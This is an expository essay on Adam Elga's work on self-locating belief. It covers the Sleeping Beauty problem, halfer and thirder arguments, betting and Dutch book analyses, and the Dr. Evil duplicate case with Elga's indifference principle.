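# Adam Elga on self-locating belief: Sleeping Beauty and Dr. Evil

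## Adam Elga and his argument that Sleeping Beauty should answer one third

Adam Elga is a professor of philosophy at Princeton University who works on rational belief and decision. Two of his papers concern self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about who or when one is. In *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000), Elga asked how confident a person who has lost track of the day should be about how a coin landed. In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), he asked how seriously a man should take the possibility that he is a newly made duplicate of himself. Similar questions arise in cosmology, where some theories imply that the universe contains a great many observers with experiences like ours, and in the argument that we live in a computer simulation.

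Elga took his doctorate at MIT in 2001 with a dissertation subtitled "Essays on Entropy", listed in Philosophie.ch's bibliography of his work. His Princeton University page lists courses going back to that autumn. He still works on self-location, and devoted his 2025 graduate seminar, *Decision Theory*, to it, along with scepticism and anthropic reasoning (drawing conclusions about the world from the fact that one is there to observe it).

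Much of his other work is about how to respond to evidence about one's own reliability. In *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007), he defends the "equal weight view" of disagreement. When an adviser disagrees with you, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given, before thinking the question through, to being right if a disagreement arose in those circumstances. Otherwise, Elga argues, you could conclude that you were the better judge just by counting your disagreements and deciding that you were right in most of them. *How to disagree about how to disagree* (2007) concedes that a rule of always moving somewhat toward the other person's view becomes incoherent when the dispute is about disagreement itself, and exempts that one topic. *On overrating oneself... and knowing it* (2003) starts from psychological studies in which most people overrate their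 own abilities. Elga admits that he still had this bias after reading them, and says he wavers between a reflective state in which he allows for it and an everyday one in which he does not. With Andy Egan, in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005), he proved limits on how mistaken a person can reasonably think she is. "Lucky to Be Rational", an unpublished talk from 2008, defends keeping a belief after learning that some irrelevant factor influenced it, so long as one has lived up to one's own standards of reasoning. His list of publications also includes "Bayesian humility" (2016) and two papers with Agustín Rayo (2021 and 2022) on fragmentation, the idea that a single mind holds several partly separate bodies of belief.

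### Credence and centred worlds

A credence is a degree of belief, measured from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone with credence 0.7 in rain tomorrow is fairly confident that it will rain. Their remaining uncertainty is about what the world is like, and a description of the world that included tomorrow's weather would remove it.

Even a complete description of events would leave some uncertainty. Elga illustrates this with an everyday case from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, which he retold in a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. You wake in the dark and, before looking at the clock, wonder what time it is. Most nights you wake at three and again at four, and you never remember the earlier waking. Suppose you are sure that tonight is such a night. You then know everything relevant about the night's events, including that you wake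 at both three and four, but you don't know which waking you are having now. Elga is inclined to split his credence evenly, since the evidence favours neither hour.

Philosophers represent this sort of ignorance with centred worlds, a device Elga takes from David Lewis. An ordinary possible world is a complete way things might be, from the beginning of time to the end. A centred world is a possible world with one individual and one time in it marked as "me, now". The clock case has one possible world and two centred worlds, one with the mark on you at three and the other with the mark on you at four. A self-locating belief is a belief about which individual and time are marked.

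The two kinds of uncertainty interact in Sleeping Beauty, unlike in the clock case, where the time is irrelevant to everything else you are wondering about.

### The Sleeping Beauty problem

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it, so every waking feels to her like the first. Beauty knows all of this in advance. When she wakes, what should her credence be that the coin landed heads?

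As Elga points out, the drug does not have to exist for the problem to arise, as long as Beauty believes the set-up is as described. He asks about her first awakening, but the same answer applies to the second because she cannot tell them apart.

People called halfers think Beauty should answer 1/2. She knew on Sunday that the coin was fair and that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing new when she wakes. Others, called thirders, think she should answer 1/3. If the researchers ran the experiment a thousand times, they would expect about 500 wakings after heads and 1,000 after tails, so about a third of all wakings would follow heads.

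The problem is older than Elga's paper. Arnold Zuboff, a philosopher at University College London, devised examples of this kind in unpublished work in the mid-1980s. In his versions, which run over a large number of days, the sleeper is woken every day if the coin falls one way and only on one randomly chosen day if it falls the other. Zuboff was interested in personal identity, and he went on to argue that all conscious experience belongs to a single subject. He later wrote a Princeton dissertation, *Time, Self and Sleeping Beauty*, which Elga helped examine. Stalnaker learned of such examples from Zuboff's work and named the problem, and Elga learned of it from Stalnaker.

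The problem also arose separately in game theory. In 1997 Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein included a version of Sleeping Beauty as Example 5 in a paper on decisions by people with imperfect memory. They gave the reasoning for both answers and did not choose between them. In the same year Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry analysed a similar problem using fair lotteries, and their method gives 1/3 when applied to Beauty. Elga added an argument for 1/3 that does not rely on bets or long runs of repeated trials.

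### The derivation of one third

When Beauty wakes, she is certain that she is in one of three situations:

- H1: the coin landed heads and it is Monday.
- T1: the coin landed tails and it is Monday.
- T2: the coin landed tails and it is Tuesday.

The coin lands heads in H1 and tails in T1 and T2, so H1 belongs to a different possible world from the other two. T1 and T2 belong to the same world, because Beauty wakes twice if the coin lands tails, and they differ only in which of the two wakings is happening now.

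Let P stand for the credences Beauty ought to have on waking. If the coin lands heads, she wakes only on Monday, so her credence in heads is P(H1). Elga finds this value by establishing two equalities that use conditional credence. P(A | B), read "A given B", is the share of her credence in B that falls on A.

He begins with T1 and T2. Imagine that someone tells Beauty, just after she wakes, that the coin landed tails. She now knows she is in T1 or T2. The two situations feel exactly alike from inside. They also belong to the same possible world, so no fact about the coin, the researchers or anything else could make one a better bet than the other. She should therefore give them equal credence:

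P(T1 | T1 or T2) = P(T2 | T1 or T2)

Both sides are shares of the same total, so P(T1) = P(T2).

Elga says that even a "highly restricted principle of indifference" is enough to justify equal credence in T1 and T2. The traditional principle of indifference tells a person to spread credence evenly over possibilities whenever she has no evidence favouring one of them. It has a poor reputation, partly because possibilities can differ in plausibility before any evidence comes in. One scientific theory may be simple and its rival contrived, and hardly anyone thinks the two should get equal credence at the start. That objection doesn't apply to T1 and T2, because they are two moments in the same possible world. Elga stated and defended the restricted principle in full only in the Dr. Evil paper.

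The equality of H1 and T1 is harder to establish, because here the possibilities lie in different worlds. Elga first observes that the researchers could either toss the coin before Monday and act on the result, or wake Beauty on Monday, put her back to sleep, and only then toss the coin to decide whether to wake her again. He says her credence on waking ought to be the same whichever method they use. In the Carroll interview he defended this with the example of a coin that is tossed early and kept in a sealed box, where nobody looks at it until Monday night. It is hard to see why Beauty should think any differently in that case than if the toss took place on Monday night. Most people treat lottery draws the same way and do not care whether the draw has already happened, provided no one has peeked.

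So suppose that the researchers toss the coin late, and that Beauty knows it. Now imagine that someone tells her, just after she wakes, that it is Monday. This rules out T2 and leaves H1 and T1. To believe she is in H1 is now to believe that a fair coin, which no one has tossed yet, will land heads. Elga takes it that her credence in this ought to be 1/2. The coin's result will settle whether she wakes tomorrow, but in his view that is irrelevant to how a fair coin is likely to fall. Hence:

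P(H1 | H1 or T1) = 1/2

which means that P(H1) = P(T1). All three credences are then equal, and since they must add up to 1, each is 1/3.

Nearly all the later controversy concerns this half of the derivation. Lewis, who replied to Elga the following year in defence of 1/2, accepted that T1 and T2 deserve equal credence but denied that Beauty should think heads and tails equally likely after hearing that it is Monday. The derivation also assumes, as Elga brought out when he went through the argument with Carroll, that hearing it is Monday rules out T2 without changing the ratio between Beauty's credences in H1 and T1. Without this assumption, we could not infer what Beauty should have thought before the news from the 50/50 verdict after it. People ordinarily treat news this way when it eliminates one possibility and is neutral between the rest. Some philosophers reject the assumption for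 self-locating news, and hold that Beauty should have credence 1/2 in heads both before and after she learns the day.

### Why the argument is not a matter of counting to three

Elga does not give each possibility a third merely because there are three of them. That would be a bad argument, since a person who buys a lottery ticket may win or lose, but her chance of winning is not a half.

A biased coin shows how Elga's reasoning differs from merely counting situations. If the coin had a 1/4 chance of landing heads and the experiment were otherwise the same, there would still be three situations, H1, T1 and T2, so someone who only counted them would still answer 1/3. That would be absurd, because waking up would have made Beauty *more* confident of heads than she was on Sunday, even though heads leads to fewer wakings.

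If the coin has a 1/4 chance of landing heads, Elga's two steps give a different result. T1 and T2 are still indistinguishable moments in one world, so P(T1) = P(T2) as before. But once Beauty hears that it is Monday, her credence in heads should be 1/4, which makes T1 three times as likely as H1. If P(H1) is x, then P(T1) and P(T2) are each 3x. The three sum to 7x, so x = 1/7. Beauty's credence in heads therefore falls from 1/4 on Sunday to 1/7 when she wakes, and T1 and T2 get 3/7 each.

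Long-run frequencies agree. Of 400 runs with this coin, about 100 would land heads and produce 100 wakings, while about 300 would land tails and produce 600. Heads-wakings are 100 out of 700, or one in seven. In general, if the chance of heads is p, the same reasoning gives

P(H1) = p / (2 − p)

which is 1/3 for a fair coin and 1/7 when p is 1/4.

Elga told Carroll that the three credences are equal more or less by accident, because the coin happens to be fair. The central idea of the thirder position is that a possible world gains credence from containing more wakings that feel like this one. That idea applies well beyond Sleeping Beauty. Asked whether a thirder should also favour cosmological theories on which there are many observers like us, Elga replied that consistency forces him to say yes, though he does not like it. He now calls himself only "tentatively persuaded" by the argument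 for 1/3.

### Changing one's mind without new information

On Sunday Beauty's credence in heads is 1/2, and if Elga is right, it should be 1/3 on Monday. A rational person ordinarily changes her credence because she has learned something, and when it changes for another reason, we suspect faulty reasoning. Elga argues that Beauty's credence should change even though she has neither learned anything new nor reasoned badly.

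Elga uses "new information" to mean evidence that rules out possible worlds a person's earlier evidence had left open. By this standard Beauty receives no new information when she wakes. Before the experiment she considered worlds where the coin lands heads and worlds where it lands tails, and she knew that she would wake on Monday in all of them, so waking does not rule any out. Elga adds that she might even have known on Sunday exactly what sensations she would have on waking. Nothing has gone wrong with her mind either. The researchers give her the drug only after the Monday waking, so her memory is intact on Monday morning.

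What has changed, according to Elga, is how the time bears on the coin. Suppose that on Sunday Beauty was unsure whether it was 1:01 or 1:02. Her credence in heads would have been 1/2 on the supposition that it was 1:01, and 1/2 on the supposition that it was 1:02, so the time was irrelevant to the coin. When she wakes on Monday, it has become relevant. Given that it is Monday, her credence in heads is 1/2. Given that it is Tuesday, it is 0, because she wakes on Tuesday only after tails. Her overall credence has to be an average of these two figures, weighted by how likely she thinks each day is. On the thirder's numbers she gives Monday 2/3 and Tuesday 1/3, so the average is

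(2/3 × 1/2) + (1/3 × 0) = 1/3

The calculation uses the thirder's credences, so it cannot persuade anyone who rejects them. But it shows how Beauty's credence about the coin can change even when she has ruled out no possible world. If she gives any credence to its being Tuesday, and her credence in heads given Monday remains 1/2, then her credence in heads must be below 1/2.

Lewis once asked what happens to decision theory if we replace possible worlds with centred ones, and answered "Not much." Elga concluded that the change at least raises a new question about how a rational person should revise her beliefs as time passes. The usual rule applies when evidence eliminates worlds, but it was not made for someone who knew on Sunday that it was Sunday and wakes unsure whether it is Monday or Tuesday.

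### The conflict with Reflection

The same change of credence poses a problem for Reflection, a principle that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. According to Reflection, if you are certain what credence you will rationally have tomorrow, you should have that credence now. For example, someone who is sure that reading the forecast tomorrow will make her 90 per cent confident of rain has no good reason to be less confident today.

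Philosophers already knew of exceptions to Reflection. A man who expects to be drunk by midnight, and sure that he is fit to drive, should not adopt that confidence at dinner. Someone who had sushi for breakfast should not start doubting it today because he expects to have forgotten it in a year. Defenders of Reflection could handle these cases by restricting the principle to people who expect no impairment or memory loss.

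On Sunday, Beauty can work through Elga's argument and become certain that her credence in heads on Monday will be 1/3. She is also certain that before then she will receive no new information, in Elga's sense, and suffer no mental mishap. Even a heavily qualified version of Reflection therefore requires her to lower her credence to 1/3 on Sunday. But the coin is fair, so her credence on Sunday ought to be 1/2. Elga, who credits Ned Hall with noticing the conflict, concluded that Reflection is false. One could instead take the conflict as a reason to doubt the answer 1/3, so how much it counts against Reflection depends on how strong Elga's argument for 1/3 is.

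Seven years later Elga explained the conflict differently. In *Reflection and Disagreement* he endorses Terry Horgan's diagnosis that Beauty's belief changes because she loses information about what time it is. This is consistent with the earlier paper if "information" in 2000 means facts that rule out possible worlds, since Beauty loses none of those. She does lose a self-locating belief, because she knew what day it was on Sunday and does not know on Monday. This happens even if the drug has not acted on her, because knowing that it *might* have is enough to make her unsure of the day.

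Elga illustrates this sort of loss with a case that involves no drug, adapted from one by Frank Arntzenius. You are waiting for a train and are 50 per cent confident that it will come. If it does, it will come in exactly one hour. You have no watch. After fifty-five minutes you will be unsure whether the hour has passed, and because it may have passed without a train, your confidence will drop to, say, 40 per cent. You can foresee this from the start, but it would still be silly to begin at 40 per cent, because the later figure partly reflects your having lost track of the time.

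His remedy is to amend Reflection so that it sets this effect aside. You should match your present credence to what your future self would think *if she knew what time it was*, and if she also had any information that you have now and will have lost by then. In symbols, for a person S with credences P at time t, who may have credences P′ at a later time t′,

P(H | I have P′ at t′ and I am S at t) = P′(H | X and I am S at t′)

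where H is any proposition and X is the extra information that S has at the earlier time. In the train case, your future self's credence, given that exactly fifty-five minutes have gone by, is still 50 per cent, and so is yours at the start. In Beauty's case, her Monday credence in heads is 1/3, but her Monday credence in heads *given that it is Monday* is 1/2, which is just what she thinks on Sunday.

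The amended principle lets a thirder keep a link between present and future belief, and makes it less strange that Beauty foresees a change of mind without adopting it in advance. It does not independently support 1/3, because anyone whose credence in heads is 1/2 on the supposition that it is Monday satisfies the principle, including those who answer 1/2 both before and after they learn the day.

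## The case for one half, and what bets can show

Elga and his critics disagree mainly about when Beauty should think heads and tails equally likely. Elga says she should do so once she hears that it is Monday. David Lewis, who replied to him in 2001, says she should do so as soon as she wakes.

### Lewis's reply

Lewis accepts most of Elga's argument. He agrees that Beauty is in H1, T1 or T2, that P(T1) = P(T2), and that waking rules out no possible world. He also agrees that if she hears it is Monday, she should drop T2 and keep the ratio between H1 and T1 as it was. But he rejects Elga's premise that her credence in heads should then be 1/2. He puts another premise in its place, which Elga rejects: only new and relevant evidence should change a person's credence. Beauty learns nothing on waking that bears on the coin, so her credence in heads should stay where it was on Sunday:

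P(H1) = 1/2, P(T1) = P(T2) = 1/4

If someone then tells her that it is Monday, T2 drops out and her credence in heads becomes

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3

Elga and Lewis both think that learning it is Monday doubles the odds on heads, from 1:2 to 1:1 for Elga and from 1:1 to 2:1 for Lewis.

Lewis's figures have an awkward consequence if the researchers wait until Monday night to toss the coin. When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she knows that the coin is fair and has not been tossed yet, but she is 2/3 confident that it will land heads. The problem gets worse with more wakings. If tails led to N wakings instead of two, a Beauty who reasoned like Lewis and learned that this was the first would have credence N/(N + 1) in heads, which is about 99.9 per cent for a thousand wakings.

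Lewis accepted and defended the 2/3. People should normally match their credence to a known chance, but he had long recognised an exception for evidence about how the chance process turns out. For example, someone who sees the coin land heads in a trustworthy crystal ball should not keep a credence of 1/2 in heads. In Lewis's view, Beauty gets evidence about the future when she hears that it is Monday, because she learns that she is not in it. Until then, for all she knew, it might have been Tuesday, when she is woken only if the coin landed tails.

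The comparison with a crystal ball is strained, because what appears in the ball depends on how the coin will land, whereas it is Monday however the coin will land. But thirders cannot simply call the news that it is Monday irrelevant to the coin, because it raises their own odds on heads by the same factor as it raises the halfers'.

### Double halfers

Armstrong (2017) sorts the positions in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* by which of three attractive but jointly inconsistent claims they reject. The first is that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 when she wakes, the second is that it should be 1/2 when she learns that it is Monday, and the third is that she should revise her credences in the usual way when she learns this. Elga rejects the first claim, Lewis rejects the second, and double halfers such as Nick Bostrom and Christopher Meacham reject the third.

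A double halfer can separate the question of which world is actual from the question of where she is in it. She changes her credence in a possible world only when evidence rules some world out. She then divides her credence in each world among the moments in it that might be the present. When she wakes, she has the same credences as Lewis's Beauty. Learning that it is Monday rules out no world, so her credence in the tails world stays at 1/2, all of it now assigned to T1. Her credence in heads also stays at 1/2, so she has no strange opinion about an untossed coin.

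The drawback is that double halfers respond to evidence in an unusual way. Suppose a detective has credence 1/2 that the butler did it and 1/4 each for the cook and the gardener, and then learns that the gardener has an alibi. She would ordinarily move to 2/3 for the butler and 1/3 for the cook. A detective who reasoned like a double halfer would give the gardener's whole share to the cook. Double halfers can answer that T1 and T2, unlike the cook's guilt and the gardener's, are not rival accounts of what happened, so ruling one out need not count against tails.

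### What Beauty should pay for a bet

Bets look like a way to settle the matter, since a bad credence should lose Beauty money. Suppose that each time she wakes, a bookmaker sells her a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. If the price is p, she gains 1 − p after heads. After tails she wakes twice, so she buys two worthless tickets and loses 2p. The coin is fair, so she breaks even on average when 1 − p = 2p, which gives p = 1/3.

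Now suppose the bookmaker cancels any second ticket. Beauty then loses only p after tails, so she breaks even when p is 1/2. Each side can therefore point to a betting arrangement whose break-even price matches its answer.

A more ambitious argument uses a Dutch book, which is a set of bets, each acceptable by the agent's own standards, that together guarantee a loss. Christopher Hitchcock devised one against halfers in 2004. With convenient stakes, in dollars, the bets come out as follows:

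| Bet | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Monday waking | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday waking | no bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

A halfer who evaluates each bet separately considers them all fair, so she accepts them and loses $5 however the coin lands. A thirder accepts the Sunday bet but refuses the others, because she would expect to lose about $3.33 on each.

The bookmaker doesn't need to know anything that Beauty doesn't, since he offers the same bet whenever she wakes. Hitchcock insisted on this condition. Without it, a bookmaker who knew what day it was could also exploit a thirder, whose credence in heads goes from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on Monday, by betting with her on those two days and skipping Tuesday.

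Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb objected in 2006 that betting odds and credences can differ when the number of bets depends on the outcome, as it does here. If a friend offered you an even $10 bet on heads but made you pay twice if you lost, you would refuse because of the double loss, not because you doubted that the coin was fair. A halfer might turn down the waking bets for a similar reason.

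Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, found this objection unconvincing, but they had other worries about Hitchcock's argument and constructed a new book to avoid them. The bookmaker bets with Beauty once on Sunday and once on Monday, after telling her what day it is. Suppose she follows Lewis and takes the same Sunday bet as before. On Monday her credence in heads is 2/3, so she regards a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails as fair. She again loses $5 either way. Both bets take place however the coin lands, so Bradley and Leitgeb's objection does not apply. The new book does not work against double halfers, because their credence in heads is still 1/2 when they learn that it is Monday.

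### Causal and evidential bettors

Whether a halfer may allow for the second sale when she prices a ticket depends on how she should make decisions. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it causes, and evidential decision theory evaluates it by what it is evidence for. Beauty cannot tell her wakings apart, so she can expect to choose the same way at each. Buying a ticket today does not cause her to buy one on the other day, but it is very good evidence that she does, so she may allow for the second sale under evidential decision theory but not under causal decision theory.

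An evidential halfer therefore expects to gain 1 − p after heads and lose 2p after tails, with credence 1/2 in each, and will pay up to 1/3. An evidential thirder allows for the second waking twice, once in her credence and once in the stakes. Her expected gain is

(1/3)(1 − p) − (2/3)(2p)

which is zero when p = 1/5. The highest prices are:

| | Causal | Evidential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Halfer | 1/2 | 1/3 |
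| Thirder | 1/3 | 1/5 |

A price of 1/5 is too low, and a bookmaker can exploit it. On Sunday he offers the evidential thirder a bet that wins $25 on heads and loses $25 on tails. At each waking he offers another, which wins $10 on tails and loses $30 on heads. She accepts the waking bets because she has credence 1/3 that she will lose $30 and credence 2/3 that she will win $20 over two days. But she then loses $5 overall however the coin lands, since after heads she wins $25 and loses $30, and after tails she loses $25 and wins $20. This time the evidential halfer avoids the sure loss, because she refuses the waking bets.

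So we cannot infer Beauty's credence from her bets unless we know which decision theory she uses. As Armstrong observes, a halfer who uses evidential decision theory generally acts like a thirder who uses causal decision theory. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who favours 1/2, argued in a 2008 blog post, *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, that a halfer's exposure to a Dutch book does not show that she is irrational.

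However, evidential decision theory does not reliably protect halfers from Dutch books. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) changed the experiment slightly and constructed a Dutch book against evidential bettors, whether they are halfers or thirders.

A general result supports causal thirders, but it covers only some games. In 2013, James Shaw described a game in which a causal thirder collects $200 when another policy would have averaged $250. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, showed that such failures need not come from faulty credences. In his example, which involves no coin, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times.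 Suppose she is sure that she makes the same choice on the other two days, whichever it is. Pressing Right now then earns her an extra $100 whether those choices are Left or Right. She reasons this way every time and ends up with $100, though always pressing Left would have earned her $200. Nobody disputes her credences, which are 1/3 for each day. She does badly because she cannot coordinate with herself on the other days.

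Conitzer then considered only "additive" games, where the payoffs from separate wakings add up and no choice affects a later waking. He proved that a causal thirder always gets the highest expected total in these games, and that a causal halfer sometimes does not. This is because a thirder weights each waking by the chance of the toss that leads to it, and each waking's payoff has the same weight in the expected total. A halfer gives a tails waking half the weight of a heads waking, though a dollar won at either is worth the same.

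Conitzer does not think this necessarily settles what Beauty should believe. A halfer can accept the theorem and say that it is about how to maximise a sum in which tails counts twice. A halfer can reply in the same way to *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025), which gives Beauty the goal of making her wealth grow as fast as possible, a policy known as the Kelly criterion. If Beauty bets a fraction f of her wealth on tails at even odds whenever she wakes, she keeps 1 − f of it after heads and multiplies it by (1 + f)² after tails. Her long-run growth is fastest when f = 1/3, which is the stake the ordinary Kelly formula gives for a credence of 2/3 in tails.

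### Choosing without a credence

Armstrong counts the failure of Dutch books to separate halfers from thirders among the strongest reasons to think that probability is the wrong tool for these cases. In his "anthropic decision theory", Beauty decides how to act without having to decide how confident to be. She uses only what both sides accept: the chances of the coin, the fact that her wakings are identical, and her preferences. She looks for the policy that would best serve those preferences if she followed it at every waking.

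The result depends on how much she cares about herself at other wakings. If she wants the largest total across all wakings, she should pay up to 1/3 for the heads ticket. If she cares about the average per waking, she should pay up to 1/2, because the two losses of p after tails average to p. If she is selfish and cares only about her present self, Armstrong finds that two ways of defining selfishness lead to different decisions.

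This explains why betting arguments keep producing both one half and one third, since people who set up the bets differently give Beauty different goals. But Elga asked what she should believe, and someone who has decided what to pay for a ticket can still wonder how the coin landed. Armstrong does not say which answer to Elga's question is right.

### Whether a sure loss proves irrationality

Dutch book arguments also assume that a person who accepts bets that guarantee a loss has made a mistake. Elga has questioned this assumption in work on a different subject. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003, published in *Mind* in 2004) discusses people who make infinitely many individually sensible choices and end up badly off.

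In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may eat whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from the Garden, which she wants above all to avoid. Satan points out that whatever she does with the others, she is better off taking piece 1. If she takes only finitely many others, she gets more apple without penalty, and if she takes infinitely many, she will be expelled anyway. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all.

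If Eve can choose the whole set at once, the authors say, she need not accept this reasoning, because in infinite cases it can be rational to pass up an option that is better whatever else one does. But if she decides piece by piece, cannot commit herself in advance, and is sure that no choice will influence a later one, she is rationally required to take every piece. To make this easier to accept, they imagine infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles, each advising on one piece. Every adviser should recommend taking it, even though together they get Eve expelled. The authors say that people like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

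Beauty's situation is similar in that a halfer can see on Sunday that Hitchcock's bets will ruin her, and would gladly commit herself to refusing the later ones. Without such a commitment, on each waking she treats what she does on the other day as settled and considers the bet in front of her fair. If Eve's ruin doesn't show that she is irrational, perhaps the halfer's loss doesn't either. This inference can be challenged, because Arntzenius and colleagues argue only that Dutch books have no force in infinite cases, and Beauty faces three bets at most.

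Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects their defence even for the cases they had in mind. He argues that its underlying principle has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and that we should not excuse a decision rule merely because it leads to disaster only for people who cannot bind themselves. He had defended double halfing two years earlier, so he was not rejecting the defence to protect thirders' favourite argument.

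### Opinion since 2020

According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 429 professional philosophers gave a view on Sleeping Beauty in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. Of these, 27.74 per cent (roughly 119 people) favoured one-third, 18.65 per cent (roughly 80) favoured one-half, and the remaining 53.61 per cent fell under "other". A further 702 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

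Recent work has not settled the dispute, but one paper may explain why it continues. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, agrees that Beauty's evidence on Monday morning supports 1/3, but argues that she should wake with credence 1/2. He asks which way of revising her Sunday beliefs would make her later beliefs as accurate as possible, given that she may lose information overnight. This standard usually agrees with the rule of following one's present evidence, but Schwarz thinks the two conflict here, and that halfers and thirders may each be right about one of them. However, measuring accuracy raises the same problem as counting bets. Credence 1/3 is best if Beauty wants the smallest total error over all her wakings, and 1/2 is best if she wants the smallest average error.

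In *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, Zhang (2026), an Oxford physicist, argues that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics gives the right answer to the problem, and that this answer is 1/2. He objects to Elga's version in which the researchers toss the coin on Monday night, because a Beauty who hears that it is Monday then also learns that they have not tossed it yet, which she would not learn in the original experiment. Zhang therefore has them toss it on Sunday but use the result only to decide whether to wake her on Tuesday. He calculates that her credence in heads on hearing that it is Monday should be 2/3. But he starts from P(H1) = 1/2 for heads and Monday and P(T1) = 1/4 for tails and Monday, which are the figures in dispute. He also argues that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the problem. If he is right, thirders are exposed to a Dutch book.

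Walleghem's (2026) doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality*, devotes a chapter to defending the opposing answer, 1/3, with a story about a Prince Probability, who changes his forecast of the coin when he meets Beauty. An outsider who visits on a randomly chosen day and finds her awake should lower his credence in heads to 1/3, because he was certain to find her awake if the coin landed tails but had only an even chance if it landed heads. Halfers can reply that the visitor might have found her asleep, whereas Beauty could never have found herself asleep.

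Early in 2026 a blogger asked seven language models, four American (including Claude Opus 4.5 and ChatGPT 5.2) and three Chinese, for their "personal answers" to the Sleeping Beauty problem, and all seven gave 1/3. The blogger called this an exploration and said a proper test would need thousands of runs per model. The word "personal" may have influenced the replies, and the stated confidence varied with the phrasing. Two models had access to the blogger's account preferences, although anonymous attempts gave much the same results. Claude could sometimes be talked into double halfing, with 55 per cent confidence. The blogger suggested that the models may have learned 1/3 from their training text, in which case their agreement adds little to the published arguments.

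## Dr. Evil, duplicates and the principle of indifference

Elga and Lewis agree that Beauty should give equal credence to T1 and T2, her two wakings after tails. Elga gave his full defense of this step in the Dr. Evil paper, which deals with uncertainty about who one is rather than what day it is.

Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, ready to launch a bomb that will destroy the Earth. He receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force (PDF) saying that it has just made an exact duplicate of him. The PDF keeps the duplicate, Dup, in a replica of the battlestation, where his experiences match Dr. Evil's at every moment, so Dup is reading the same message. If Dup acts in the next ten minutes as though he were shutting down the battlestation and surrendering, the PDF will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the PDF never sends false or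 misleading messages. Should he surrender?

The PDF cannot reach Dr. Evil, and he does not care what happens to a duplicate, so the threat can influence him only if he doubts that he is Dr. Evil. Elga therefore separates what Dr. Evil should believe about who he is from what he should do, given that belief and his values. Most of the paper is about belief. There is no fixed probability of being Dup at which he should surrender, since a man who dreads torture may surrender at only 10 per cent and a fanatic may hold out at 50 per cent.

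### Why memory does not settle who he is

Elga holds that people should normally trust their memories, but not when they are sure that their present state of mind occurs twice and that the memories are misleading in one of the two cases. Dr. Evil therefore can't rely on his memories of growing up as an evil mastermind to show that he is not the duplicate. Elga supports this with a variant of Stalnaker's clock case, in which O'Leary is locked in the trunk of his car overnight and knows that he will wake at one o'clock and again at two. When he wakes at one, he remembers no earlier waking, but he would not remember one at two either, so his lack of such a memory is no evidence about the time.

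Dr. Evil can still partly trust his memories. Elga compares him to someone with a transplanted memory of holding a one-eyed teddy bear. She can be confident that somebody once held such a bear, and just as confident that she never did. Dr. Evil can likewise be sure that his memories accurately record Dr. Evil's childhood without being sure that the childhood was his.

### What Indifference requires

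So far Elga has argued only that Dr. Evil should be unsure who he is. To say how unsure, he calls two centred worlds "similar" if they meet two conditions:

- They belong to the same possible world, and so differ at most in which person or time has the mark "me, now".
- They are subjectively indistinguishable, which means that they feel the same from inside, apparent memories included.

Elga's Indifference principle is that one should give equal credence to similar centred worlds. Dr. Evil should therefore be exactly as confident that he is Dup as that he is Dr. Evil.

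Without the condition about possible worlds, the principle would be what Elga calls an "absurd claim that I don't endorse". In some possible world, you are a brain in a vat with experiences exactly like your current ones. Without the condition, you would have to consider this as likely as being an ordinary person reading a page. Elga's principle doesn't require this, because the two situations belong to different possible worlds, and one world can be far more plausible than the other.

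Indifference does have sceptical consequences if the vats are in your own world. Elga borrows a story from Hartry Field about a maintenance man who, while dusting some brains in vats, notices that they are all receiving their experiences from a program labelled "Maintenance man dusts brains in vats". If he is confident that a great many of the brains are in exactly his state of mind, he should be confident that he is one of them. Elga thinks we can reasonably dismiss the idea that the world is nothing like it seems, even if our evidence does not rule it out. But he doesn't think someone who already believes in the duplicates, and is only wondering which of them he is, can dismiss the possibility of being a brain in a vat in this way.

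### Al, the coin and the coma

Elga's argument for Indifference uses three cases about a man called Al, who always knows the arrangements in advance.

In Duplication, researchers copy Al while he sleeps, and the next morning he and the duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Elga wants to show that Al should divide his credence evenly between being Al and being the duplicate.

Toss and Duplication is the same, except that the researchers also toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of heads. They make the duplicate however it lands, so adding the coin should not affect Al's opinion about who he is. He now divides his credence among four centred worlds: HA (heads, and I am Al), HD (heads, and I am the duplicate), TA (tails, and I am Al) and TD (tails, and I am the duplicate). Elga makes three claims about what he should think on waking:

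1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent: P(heads) = 0.1.
2. It should be the same on the supposition that he is Al: P(heads | HA or TA) = 0.1.
3. It should also be the same on the supposition that he is in either HA or TD: P(heads | HA or TD) = 0.1.

Premise 1 follows from the known chance of heads. Premise 2 is plausible because the coin made no difference to the duplication. Premise 3 concerns stranger news, that either the coin landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

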